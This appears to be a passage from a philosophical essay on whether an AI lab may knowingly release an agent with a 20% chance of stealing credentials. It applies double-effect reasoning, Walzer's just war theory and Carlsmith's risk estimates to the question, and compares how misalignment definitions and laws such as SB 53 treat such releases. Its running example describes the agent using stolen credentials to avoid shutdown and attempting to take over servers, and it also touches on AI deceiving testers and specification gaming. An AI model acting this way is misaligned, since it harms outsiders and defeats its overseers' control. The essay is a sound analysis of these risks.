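The lab releases its agent to stay ahead of a rival. In the two-lab game, a lab that deploys alone gains only the market share its rival loses, so staying ahead moves money from one company to another. This matters to the lab's shareholders but gives the people whose credentials are at risk no reason to accept the danger. The benefits that could justify the release go mainly to customers, who get a useful agent sooner.

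Only the benefits that depend on releasing the agent *now* should count. A lab may believe its agents will eventually help cure diseases, but if it could release a safer version in three months, waiting would only delay the cures. Suppose customers gain $40 million from each month of use, the thefts would cost outsiders $1 billion, and three more months of work would cut the chance of thefts from 20% to 5%. Waiting would cost customers $120 million and save outsiders $150 million on average, so it would be better to wait, even if the agent's benefits over several years were far larger than the harm.

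Adding up benefits in this way may also count benefits of the wrong kind. *Proportionality and Necessity*, an essay by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, explains that in traditional just war theory, a war can be wrong even if it would have the best outcome overall, because only a few types of good can justify a war, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide. A similar rule for AI might be that no amount of convenience justifies a risk of mass death. The rule would be too strict for smaller harms, since delivery vans injure people every year and few of us think deliveries should stop. Getting a useful product three months early might justify a small risk of stolen passwords, but it is hard to see how it could justify a real chance of catastrophe.

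Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about the largest risks. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he writes that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the existential risk of developing superintelligence. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learn to build it more safely.

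Cataldo reports that Catholic writers generally used five standards to decide how grave a reason had to be. They apply to the lab as follows.

| Standard | The lab's case |
|---|---|
| How bad the harm is | Companies can replace stolen credentials, but they may not be able to stop an agent that uses them to avoid shutdown |
| How far the harm depends on the act | This agent can't steal from anyone outside the lab if the lab keeps it contained, though a rival's agent may do so later |
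| How close the harm is to the act | Months may pass, and the agent's own choices come in between |
| How certain the harm is | 20% within a year |
| How strong the duty to prevent the harm is | Strong, because the lab built the agent and can restrict it |

The lab's best arguments for release are that the harm is uncertain and some way off. Its duty to prevent the harm counts against release, because nobody else is in as good a position to prevent it. The lab also has to weigh the probability of the harm together with its severity. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so a low probability alone doesn't make the lab's reason for release proportionate.

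Critics of double effect complain that the condition about proportion is vague, and that the verdict depends entirely on the more specific principles people use to fill it in. The lab's case supports this complaint, because Mangan's wording doesn't specify whether a gain at a rival's expense counts as a benefit, or which benefits can justify which risks. The lab needs to answer both questions before it can apply the condition.

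### Walzer's requirement

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) argues that proportion is too weak a test by itself. He retells a story from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose unit was clearing a French village by throwing bombs into cellars. German soldiers were using many of the cellars, but there were families in others. Richards and another man shouted into each cellar first, which was dangerous because any Germans inside could have come out firing. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to answer.

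Walzer points out that the usual four conditions would have allowed Richards to throw his bombs without warning. Richards was carrying out a legitimate attack, civilian deaths would have served none of his purposes, and capturing the village faster might have outweighed them. But Walzer thinks Richards was right to shout a warning, and that we should expect the same of soldiers in general. He therefore requires a second intention. People who foresee that they will harm others must also aim to reduce that harm as far as possible, and a soldier must do so "accepting costs to himself".

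A lab would make these sacrifices partly by delaying its launch. With a three-month lead, it could spend ten weeks trying to find out why its agent goes after credentials, and still launch first. It could also give up revenue, for example by making the agent ask a person before it uses any new login, or by selling it only to customers whose systems the lab can monitor. Both would make the product less attractive. The closest equivalent to Richards' shout would be to publish the 20% estimate and warn the companies whose systems the agent is likely to reach. Like the shout, this would help the other side, because the rival's sales staff would quote the estimate.

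A harder question is whether the lab must give up its position and let the rival go first. Walzer does not require soldiers to take risks that would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. During the Second World War, British and Norwegian officials wanted to destroy a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, whose heavy water could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. They sent commandos instead of bombers because a raid was less likely to injure civilians. The first attempt failed and 34 men died, but the second, in 1943, succeeded without casualties. After the Germans resumed production and tightened security, American planes bombed the plant and killed 22 Norwegian civilians. To Walzer, double effect seems to justify the bombing at that stage, but he objects that the unrevised doctrine would have justified it from the start.

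By this standard, the lab must take more precautions even if that means launching second, because it would still have a product to sell. It would reach Walzer's limit only if further delay would ruin it or leave it permanently unable to compete. Even then, it might not be entitled to release the system. Walzer adds that an attack carried out with the greatest possible care may still endanger more civilians than the target's value justifies, and that the attackers must then call it off.

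Not everyone accepts that soldiers owe this much. McMahan says the dominant view in the just war tradition is that soldiers must accept a greater risk to themselves, up to a point, to spare civilians a smaller one. But he adds that people in the tradition dispute where that point lies, and he discusses a rival doctrine that denies the requirement. The lab has less reason than a soldier to object to such a requirement, because its precautions cost it money and don't risk its employees' lives.

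Urgency can also lower the standard of care. In Walzer's example, a gas company working under a street must take very strict precautions to protect the residents, but may relax them if an explosion is imminent in the next street. A rival's launch is urgent for the lab, but it isn't an emergency for anyone else unless the rival's agent is dangerous.

### "If we do not, someone less careful will"

Some developers argue that less careful rivals are that kind of danger. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, acknowledges that the company is building what it believes may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet". It believes that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also considers commercial success central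 to its mission, because that success lets it do research on the most advanced models and influence policy and industry norms.

Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It cited "a collective action problem" and argued that a careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's post about the change, adds that the company had always expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone.

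In a later copy of the policy, Anthropic says that the situation the new rule was meant for "has not yet arisen", though it considers it likely enough to prepare for. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far the company broke its promises by making the change.

Carlsmith makes the argument much more starkly. As he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character, he wrote that companies like Anthropic were building a technology with a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. In his view, "the only viable justifications" for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He adds that people can misuse this argument, for example if they really want "to be part of the action".

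The simplest form of the argument is that the lab's agent will replace a worse one. Suppose the lab's agent has a 20% chance of seeking power and the rival's has a 30% chance. If the lab holds back, the rival launches and the risk is 30%. If the lab's release keeps the rival's agent off the market, the risk falls to 20%. But if both agents end up on the market and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one will seek power is 44%. The lab's release therefore lowers the overall risk only if it has more than about a 58% chance of keeping the rival's agent off the market, and a three-month head start is unlikely to make the chance that high.

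The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would probably tell George to accept. Williams objected that this makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. But George's case for accepting is still stronger than the AI lab's case for release, because taking the job keeps the other chemist out of it, whereas releasing the system doesn't stop the lab's rival from launching its own agent.

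Anthropic's argument relies more on influencing its rivals and doing research they might not do than on replacing them. How much good this does is hard to estimate, but the argument supports staying near the frontier better than it supports any particular release, because a lab can hold back a model it fears and still sell and study an older one.

The argument also depends on the lab using its influence even when that costs it money. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is wary of counting on it to act well at significant cost to its business. He thinks there may come a time when it should drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. In a reply to a reader, he said that owning shares in an AI company can bias employees' judgment about such decisions, and that he planned to accept Anthropic's shares for now.

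Most competitors can correctly make the same argument. Suppose nine labs each have an agent with a 20% chance of seeking power, and a tenth has one with a 40% chance. Each of the nine can truthfully say that if it holds back, someone less careful will go ahead. If only the tenth lab releases its agent, the risk is 40%. If all ten do, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one agent will seek power is about 92%. Each of the nine compared itself only with the worst lab and overlooked the other eight, which were releasing agents for the same reason.

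Carlsmith considers a version of this objection that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma and asks each lab to follow the policy it wants every lab to follow. He replies that some developers intend to keep racing whatever anyone else does, so a careful lab's restraint would not make them slow down. This is a good reply if the lab's main rivals are like that, but it is weaker if they say they would slow down together, as the heads of several leading companies did in September 2026 when they endorsed versions of Amodei's pacing plan.

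A lab that relies on the argument that others would go ahead regardless should therefore be trying to make that untrue. Carlsmith supports coordination and enforcement to stop anyone from building superintelligence before researchers understand how to do it safely. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz criticized an earlier essay by Amodei. As Mowshowitz reads it, Amodei said that others would go ahead regardless and ruled out doing very much about it. Amodei's later pacing proposals at least partly answer that complaint.

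### Whether competition amounts to duress

A lab might instead plead duress, saying that competition left it no choice. It would then be conceding that the release was wrong but asking us not to blame it, because the pressure was too great. By contrast, a lab that says a worse actor would have taken its place is claiming that the release was right.

Competition is a poor example of duress. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the defense requires a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. A rival that launches a better product threatens the lab's income, but lawfully. The Code also denies the defense to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where they were likely to face duress. Anthropic, for example, knew that it was entering a dangerous field. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company's founders believe that AI's impact might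 be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, but "aren’t confident it will go well". Anthropic also calls its strategy a calculated bet, which implies that it had a choice.

Armies make a similar plea when they call an attack a military necessity. Walzer calls this "a hyperbolical way of speaking, about probability and risk". An action is strictly necessary to improve the odds of victory only if nothing else would improve them, and commanders nearly always have other options. When a manager says that the lab *had* to launch, we can ask how a month's delay would have changed its chances.

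Walzer also discusses a case in which both sides broke the same rule. The laws of naval warfare required a warship to provide for the safety of a merchant crew before sinking their ship. In the First World War, submarine commanders openly refused to do this. Submarines were too small to take the crews on board and too vulnerable to surface before firing, and defenders of the German policy argued that the only alternative was to concede control of the sea to the British. After the Second World War, the judges at Nuremberg affirmed that a commander who can't rescue the crew may not sink the ship. But they did not base the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the rule, given evidence that American and British submarines had done much the same.

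Walzer thinks that this was a proper decision for a court but that it leaves the moral question open. A regulator may likewise find it unfair to punish one lab for what all its competitors do, but this doesn't show that any of them is entitled to do it.

### People who did not agree to the risk

Judging proportion means weighing benefits against harms, and consent doesn't fit easily into that. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point about dying patients, whose agreement affects what a doctor may do but isn't itself a harm or benefit for the doctor to weigh. Cataldo describes the four conditions of double effect as a threshold test, not a complete moral principle. So the lab could meet all four and still wrong the people it puts at risk.

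The lab's customers can consent to the risk if the lab tells them about the 20% estimate, but the owners of other systems can't, and may never have heard of the agent. A patient who agrees to risky surgery has a lower risk of death with the operation than without it, whereas the release raises the risk to those owners, mostly for other people's benefit. If the release really did keep a more dangerous agent off the market, the owners' overall risk would fall, and the lab would be more like a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient in an emergency.

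We can't require everybody's consent to every risk, or nobody could drive. Usually, public authorities decide which risks companies may impose on strangers, and courts make companies pay for some of the damage. Carlsmith thinks companies shouldn't be able to take the largest risks at all: "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive. Ideally, he would deny that power to any single government or international project too, but he is less sure this is feasible.

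It is not obvious what kind of public agreement would be enough. Several employees of leading labs signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed, he said he supports the right kind of global ban but wanted to think more about how much public support people should demand, beyond what democracies normally require, for technology that is *otherwise safe*. His doubt doesn't help the lab in the running case, because the lab can't claim that its agent is safe.

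### Critics who deny that intention affects permission

Some philosophers think a person's intentions don't affect whether an act is permissible. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She argued that it would be very odd to tell him he may do it if he intends to destroy the factory but not if he intends to kill the children. The same bombs would fall on the same buildings either way, and examining his own intentions would not tell him whether he may drop them.

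In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon argued that double effect nevertheless seems plausible because we confuse judging whether an action is permissible with judging how the person decided on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics of this kind hold that intending a harm doesn't make an otherwise permissible action wrong, but can show what was wrong with the person's reasoning. Kamm, in *Failures of Just War Theory*, also criticizes the doctrine's ban on intending harm, and considers cases in which even terror bombing would be permissible.

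The doctrine still has defenders. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that even its critics refer to its intuitive appeal and think they need lengthy arguments against it. A defender could tell Thomson that the pilot's intention is more than a private feeling, because it affects what he will do next. If the hospital moves to another town, a pilot who intends to kill the children will follow it. Thomson could answer that this would be a second bombing, which we can judge separately.

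Suppose the reluctant lab and the profitable lab release identical agents with identical precautions, and the thefts do the same damage. Traditional double effect could permit the reluctant lab's release and forbid the profitable lab's. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, either both releases are permissible or neither is. On Scanlon's view, we can still criticize how the profitable lab made its decision and expect that lab to resist a fix.

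The reluctant lab gains little by showing that the misbehavior is "unintended". Double effect would still require the lab to have a grave enough reason for releasing the system and, on Walzer's version, to make sacrifices to reduce the harm. If double effect is mistaken, the same considerations probably decide whether the release is permissible, regardless of what the lab intends.

The critic who says that the lab intended the thefts because it accepted the risk cannot use the doctrine's ban on intended harm to condemn only the release. If everything that people foresee as certain or probable counts as intended, as Sidgwick proposed, the ban also covers the tactical bomber, the firm that expects a death while digging its tunnels, and the health service that expects a few severe reactions to its vaccines. To avoid condemning all of them, the critic has to give up either the broad definition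 of intention or the ban.

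## What changes with the label

Calling the thefts "unintended" does little to justify the lab's release, but it can affect how people estimate the risk and whom they expect to deal with it. Carlsmith's risk estimate includes only catastrophes that begin with unintended power-seeking. A reader who considers misbehavior intended when developers knowingly release an AI that may misbehave will get a lower estimate from the same beliefs about the future.

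### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could do with power over people. In 2021, Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

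| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
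| 5. Some of this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He thought he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise. He didn't put much weight on these figures. His low and high estimates for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, he raised his total to more than 10%.

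His 5% includes cases where developers know about the danger. Under the third premise, he counts developers who are too willing to "knowingly deploy" a dangerous system, and under the fourth, those who start using such systems despite the risk. He can include both because he chose in footnote 53 to call these cases unintended.

Suppose the deployer knew the AI might misbehave in half of the scenarios covered by the fourth premise. Carlsmith doesn't estimate this share, so the half is only an illustration. If we count these cases as intended and exclude them, the fourth premise falls from 65% to 32.5%, and the product falls to about 2.6%. The total risk of catastrophe doesn't change, because the excluded cases still account for the other 2.6%.

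This calculation assumes that power-seeking is equally likely to get out of control whether or not the deployer expected it, but developers who expect trouble may prepare for it better. If the fifth premise were 30% likely in the scenarios where the deployer knew and 50% likely in the others, the average would still be 40%, but excluding the first group would leave a total of about 3.2%.

The calculation also assumes that each scenario belongs entirely to one group, although the fourth premise adds up the damage from many systems. If systems released knowingly cause $700 billion of damage and systems released unknowingly cause $500 billion, the total of $1.2 trillion satisfies the premise. Without the knowing releases, the remaining damage is below Carlsmith's threshold, so the estimate excludes the whole scenario, including the damage that nobody expected.

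The reclassification matters even though Carlsmith's uncertainty is much larger than a factor of two, because his estimate could already be too high or too low, while excluding these cases can only lower it. The exclusion would also be hard to notice in a published figure, because readers rarely see which scenarios an author left out.

The sixth premise raises a related question about whose intentions count. Carlsmith is concerned with the *unintentional* disempowerment of humanity. He allows that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, but wants people to choose it "on purpose, with full knowledge". Even if a developer's acceptance of the risk counted as intending the outcome, humanity would not have chosen it, because one company's decision would have forced it on everyone else.

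### Adding up estimates from different authors

Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes that don't center on misaligned power-seeking, such as ones in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways". An estimate of the total risk from AI therefore has to include a separate estimate of misuse, perhaps from another author, who may distinguish misuse from misalignment differently.

Suppose two authors both expect a 2.5% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking that surprises the deployer, a 2.5% chance from power-seeking that the deployer knowingly risked, and a 3% chance from people who use AI to cause harm on purpose. For simplicity, only one of these can happen. The first author follows Carlsmith and counts the cases where the deployer knew the risk as misalignment, while the second counts them as misuse.

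| | Misalignment | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Second author | 2.5% | 5.5% | 8% |

Adding the first author's misalignment figure to the second author's misuse figure gives 10.5%, which counts the knowing cases twice. Adding the first author's misuse figure to the second author's misalignment figure gives 5.5%, which leaves those cases out, and a reader couldn't detect either mistake from the total.

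A third figure, for structural risk, could make this worse, since the same release might count as both misalignment and a result of competition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says its four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". It groups risks by the remedies they need, so someone planning remedies can safely put one case under two headings, but someone adding up probabilities would count it twice. The simplest solution is for authors to estimate the total first, then say how much of it comes from developers who expected the danger.

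A definition can exclude evidence in a similar way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes "specification gaming" as a case where a system learns the goal its designers specified, but this goal diverges from what they intended "in unforeseen ways". One of its examples is a healthcare system that predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than they were. If a hospital learned this and kept using the system, the divergence would no longer be unforeseen, so the case would no longer fit the definition. Yet the system would be making the same error for the same reason, and the harm to patients would be at least as great.

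Hadshar also quotes an older definition that avoids this problem, under which specification gaming satisfies the literal objective "without achieving the intended outcome". She finds strong evidence that specification gaming happens, and as researchers collect more examples, developers will more often predict new ones. A definition that required surprise would then exclude more and more cases because people understood them better.

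### Matching the remedy to the developer

The labels also suggest who should act. "Misalignment" sounds like a problem for researchers, who need to learn how to make systems behave, while a deliberate release sounds like a problem for lawmakers. A knowing deployment needs work from both, because the developer would prefer a safe system but will release an unsafe one if it has to.

Carlsmith explains the incentive with an analogy. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, carpenters have an incentive to build them, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. A carpenter may already know that the tables are flammable, so telling him won't help. But if someone invents a fire-resistant table that costs the same, he will gladly make it. Similarly, technical research can help a developer who already knows about the danger by giving it something better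 to release.

This only works if making the system safer doesn't add too much expense or sacrifice too much capability. Researchers call these losses an "alignment tax". Carlsmith points out that if the tax is high, cautious developers will be at a disadvantage unless there is strong coordination.

The two-lab game shows how high the tax can be. When both labs deploy, each agent has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in which each lab would lose 40. Suppose Lab A could make its own agent completely safe by giving up some of its market. This would lower the chance of a disaster from 9.75% to 5%, which is worth 1.9 to A. If the lost market is worth less than 1.9, A will adopt the fix without any law. If it is worth 3, A will refuse, even if outsiders would lose 4,000 in a disaster, which makes the fix worth 190 to them.

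Researchers could change A's decision by finding a version of the fix that costs less than 1.9. A court could also change it by making A pay outsiders 40 whenever its agent caused a disaster, which would raise the fix's value to A by 2, to 3.9. A modest technical advance and a modest legal change could also be enough together when neither would be enough alone.

Developers can reduce the harm from misbehavior before anyone knows how to prevent it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train the system well, with better human oversight of its work. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, by monitoring the system and restricting its access as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust. A lab that expects its agent to steal credentials can use the second immediately.

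Testing matters more for a developer that doesn't know about the danger. Carlsmith expects ordinary tests to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the system actively deceives its testers. Rules can require these tests, and regulators can share what one company learns with the others. Liability also gives a company a reason to look for problems, if it covers harms the company *should* have foreseen. Coordination can also give every lab more time to test.

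But a test only informs the developer of the danger. Suppose 100 developers are about to release dangerous systems without realizing it, and a new rule makes them run a test that reveals the danger to 80 of them. If three-quarters of those 80 go ahead anyway, the developers will still release 80 dangerous systems, 60 of them knowingly. Someone who counted only the 20 unknowing releases as misalignment would report that the problem had shrunk by 80%, when dangerous releases had fallen by only 20%. To prevent the 60 knowing releases, the rule would also have to specify what happens when a system fails the test.

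The same applies to learning from accidents. Carlsmith thinks serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. An accident may change the mind of a developer that thought its system was safe, but a developer that expected something like it has less to learn. The accident may still alarm the public enough to change what that developer can get away with.

Calling knowing deployment "misuse" could lead people to the wrong remedy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned AI with human-level general intelligence would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. They have in mind people who would use a well-behaved system to do terrible things. Better alignment would make the system more reliable for those people, but it would also stop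 the reluctant lab's agent from stealing. If an official filed both cases under "misuse", the argument against spending more on alignment would seem to apply to the lab as well, even though its agent needs more alignment.

The remedies for misuse and misalignment overlap. To reduce misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend more robust systems, AI control methods and, especially, good governance. Control methods include measures such as monitoring and access limits, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends for addressing misalignment. These measures are therefore a good place to start when people can't agree on the label.

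### What current definitions say about intent

A definition can depend on what the developer wanted, what the developer could have foreseen, or only whether people have lost control of the system. The documents that companies and governments now use differ on this, so the same takeover attempt can be treated differently depending on which document applies.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, has the most detailed definition. Behavior is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons that the system designers would not endorse". An intrinsic reason is one present in the system or its training. The paper contrasts this with an AI that jokes about death to a user without knowing the user is at a funeral. The reason for the harm lies outside the system, so the paper calls the joke a mistake.

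If the reluctant lab's agent tries to take over the company's servers because it puts finishing its task above everything else, that reason is intrinsic and the lab doesn't endorse it. The attempt is misaligned whether the lab thought it was 1% or 90% likely. The paper's criteria don't include whether the designers endorsed the *release*.

The case of the lab that profits from its agent's thefts is harder to classify. If the lab has turned down a patch to keep the fees, it arguably endorses the agent's reasons, and the thefts would not be misaligned. They would not be misuse either, because the paper defines misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent. Nor do they fit its description of structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends. Harm from an AI that its developer deliberately built to seize power would also fit none of these categories.

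The paper also mentions, under "mistakes", that competitive pressure might lead armies to deploy AI despite the risks. Harm from a system released despite known risks can therefore count as a mistake if the system doesn't realize it is doing harm. The paper sorts these cases by what the *system* knew, so the label doesn't show how much blame the developer deserves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment by the intentions of users and society as well as those of developers. A takeover attempt would therefore be misalignment even if the developer clearly foresaw it, and could be misalignment even if the developer wanted it. The report is a scientific assessment, so it places no duties on anyone.

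Governments have often preferred to talk about loss of control. Hadshar quotes the UK's description for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, which separated misuse by "a bad actor" from loss of control over advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". The reluctant lab did seek alignment, so its case belongs under loss of control. Where a lab that hardly tried belongs is less clear.

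California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, makes almost no reference to the developer's intentions. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A takeover attempt on that scale would qualify whether or not the developer wanted it.

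The word "foreseeable" suggests that the test is what a developer could have foreseen, so a lab could not easily escape the definition by avoiding testing its agent. Another kind of incident is conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft normally requires an intention to take someone else's property, so a court might still have to discuss intention, but it would be that of an imaginary human in the model's place rather than the developer's.

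A developer's knowledge does affect what it has to do under SB 53. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must follow their own published safety framework and, before or when they release a new model, publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. No developer covered by the law may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that privately puts the risk at 20% and publicly calls it negligible breaks this rule. A lab that sincerely believes the risk is negligible may also break it if that belief is unreasonable.

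SB 53 does not, however, set a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. A large developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that the strictest duties cover. That would not deter a lab that took the two-lab game seriously. The law may do more by protecting safety staff who tell the state's attorney general when they have good reason to think that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If a lab knows about a danger, some of its safety staff probably know too.

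The European Union goes further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that companies following the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks, including loss of control, which would presumably cover an attempted takeover. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and reassess it until it is acceptable.

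The developer's knowledge therefore matters more than it does in California. A lab that had put the chance of a takeover attempt at 20% would have to judge that risk acceptable, or reduce it until it was, before releasing the model. Publishing the figure would not be enough. According to the law firm BCLP, the lab would also have to give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and its safeguards before putting the model on the market. The regulator would then have a record of what the lab expected.

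The code also makes it harder for companies to avoid finding out about risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that companies will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The code aims to ensure that the systemic risks from a company's models "are acceptable", as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Its weak point is that the company itself makes the first judgment about whether they are.

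| Document | How it treats a takeover attempt that the developer foresaw but did not want | Does the developer's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's 2025 paper | Misalignment, if the system causes harm for reasons the designers would not endorse | No, and the paper creates no legal duties |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Misalignment, because it conflicts with the intentions of the developer and of society | No, and the report creates no legal duties |
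| California's SB 53 | Evading control, if the foreseeable harm is large enough | Yes, for what the developer must disclose and may say, but no level of risk rules out a release |
| EU code of practice | Presumably loss of control | Yes, because the developer must reduce a risk that it finds unacceptable |

The reluctant lab's case would not count as misuse under any of the four. The two legal documents also show that lawmakers can regulate a knowing release without first deciding whether the developer intended what followed.

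The thefts in the running case may be too small for SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Unless they could plausibly cause more than $1 billion of damage or hurt more than 50 people in one incident, SB 53 would not require the lab to tell the public about the 20% estimate before releasing its agent. But SB 53 leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, so the owners of the stolen credentials could still sue the lab under ordinary law, and the lab's written estimate might be their best evidence.
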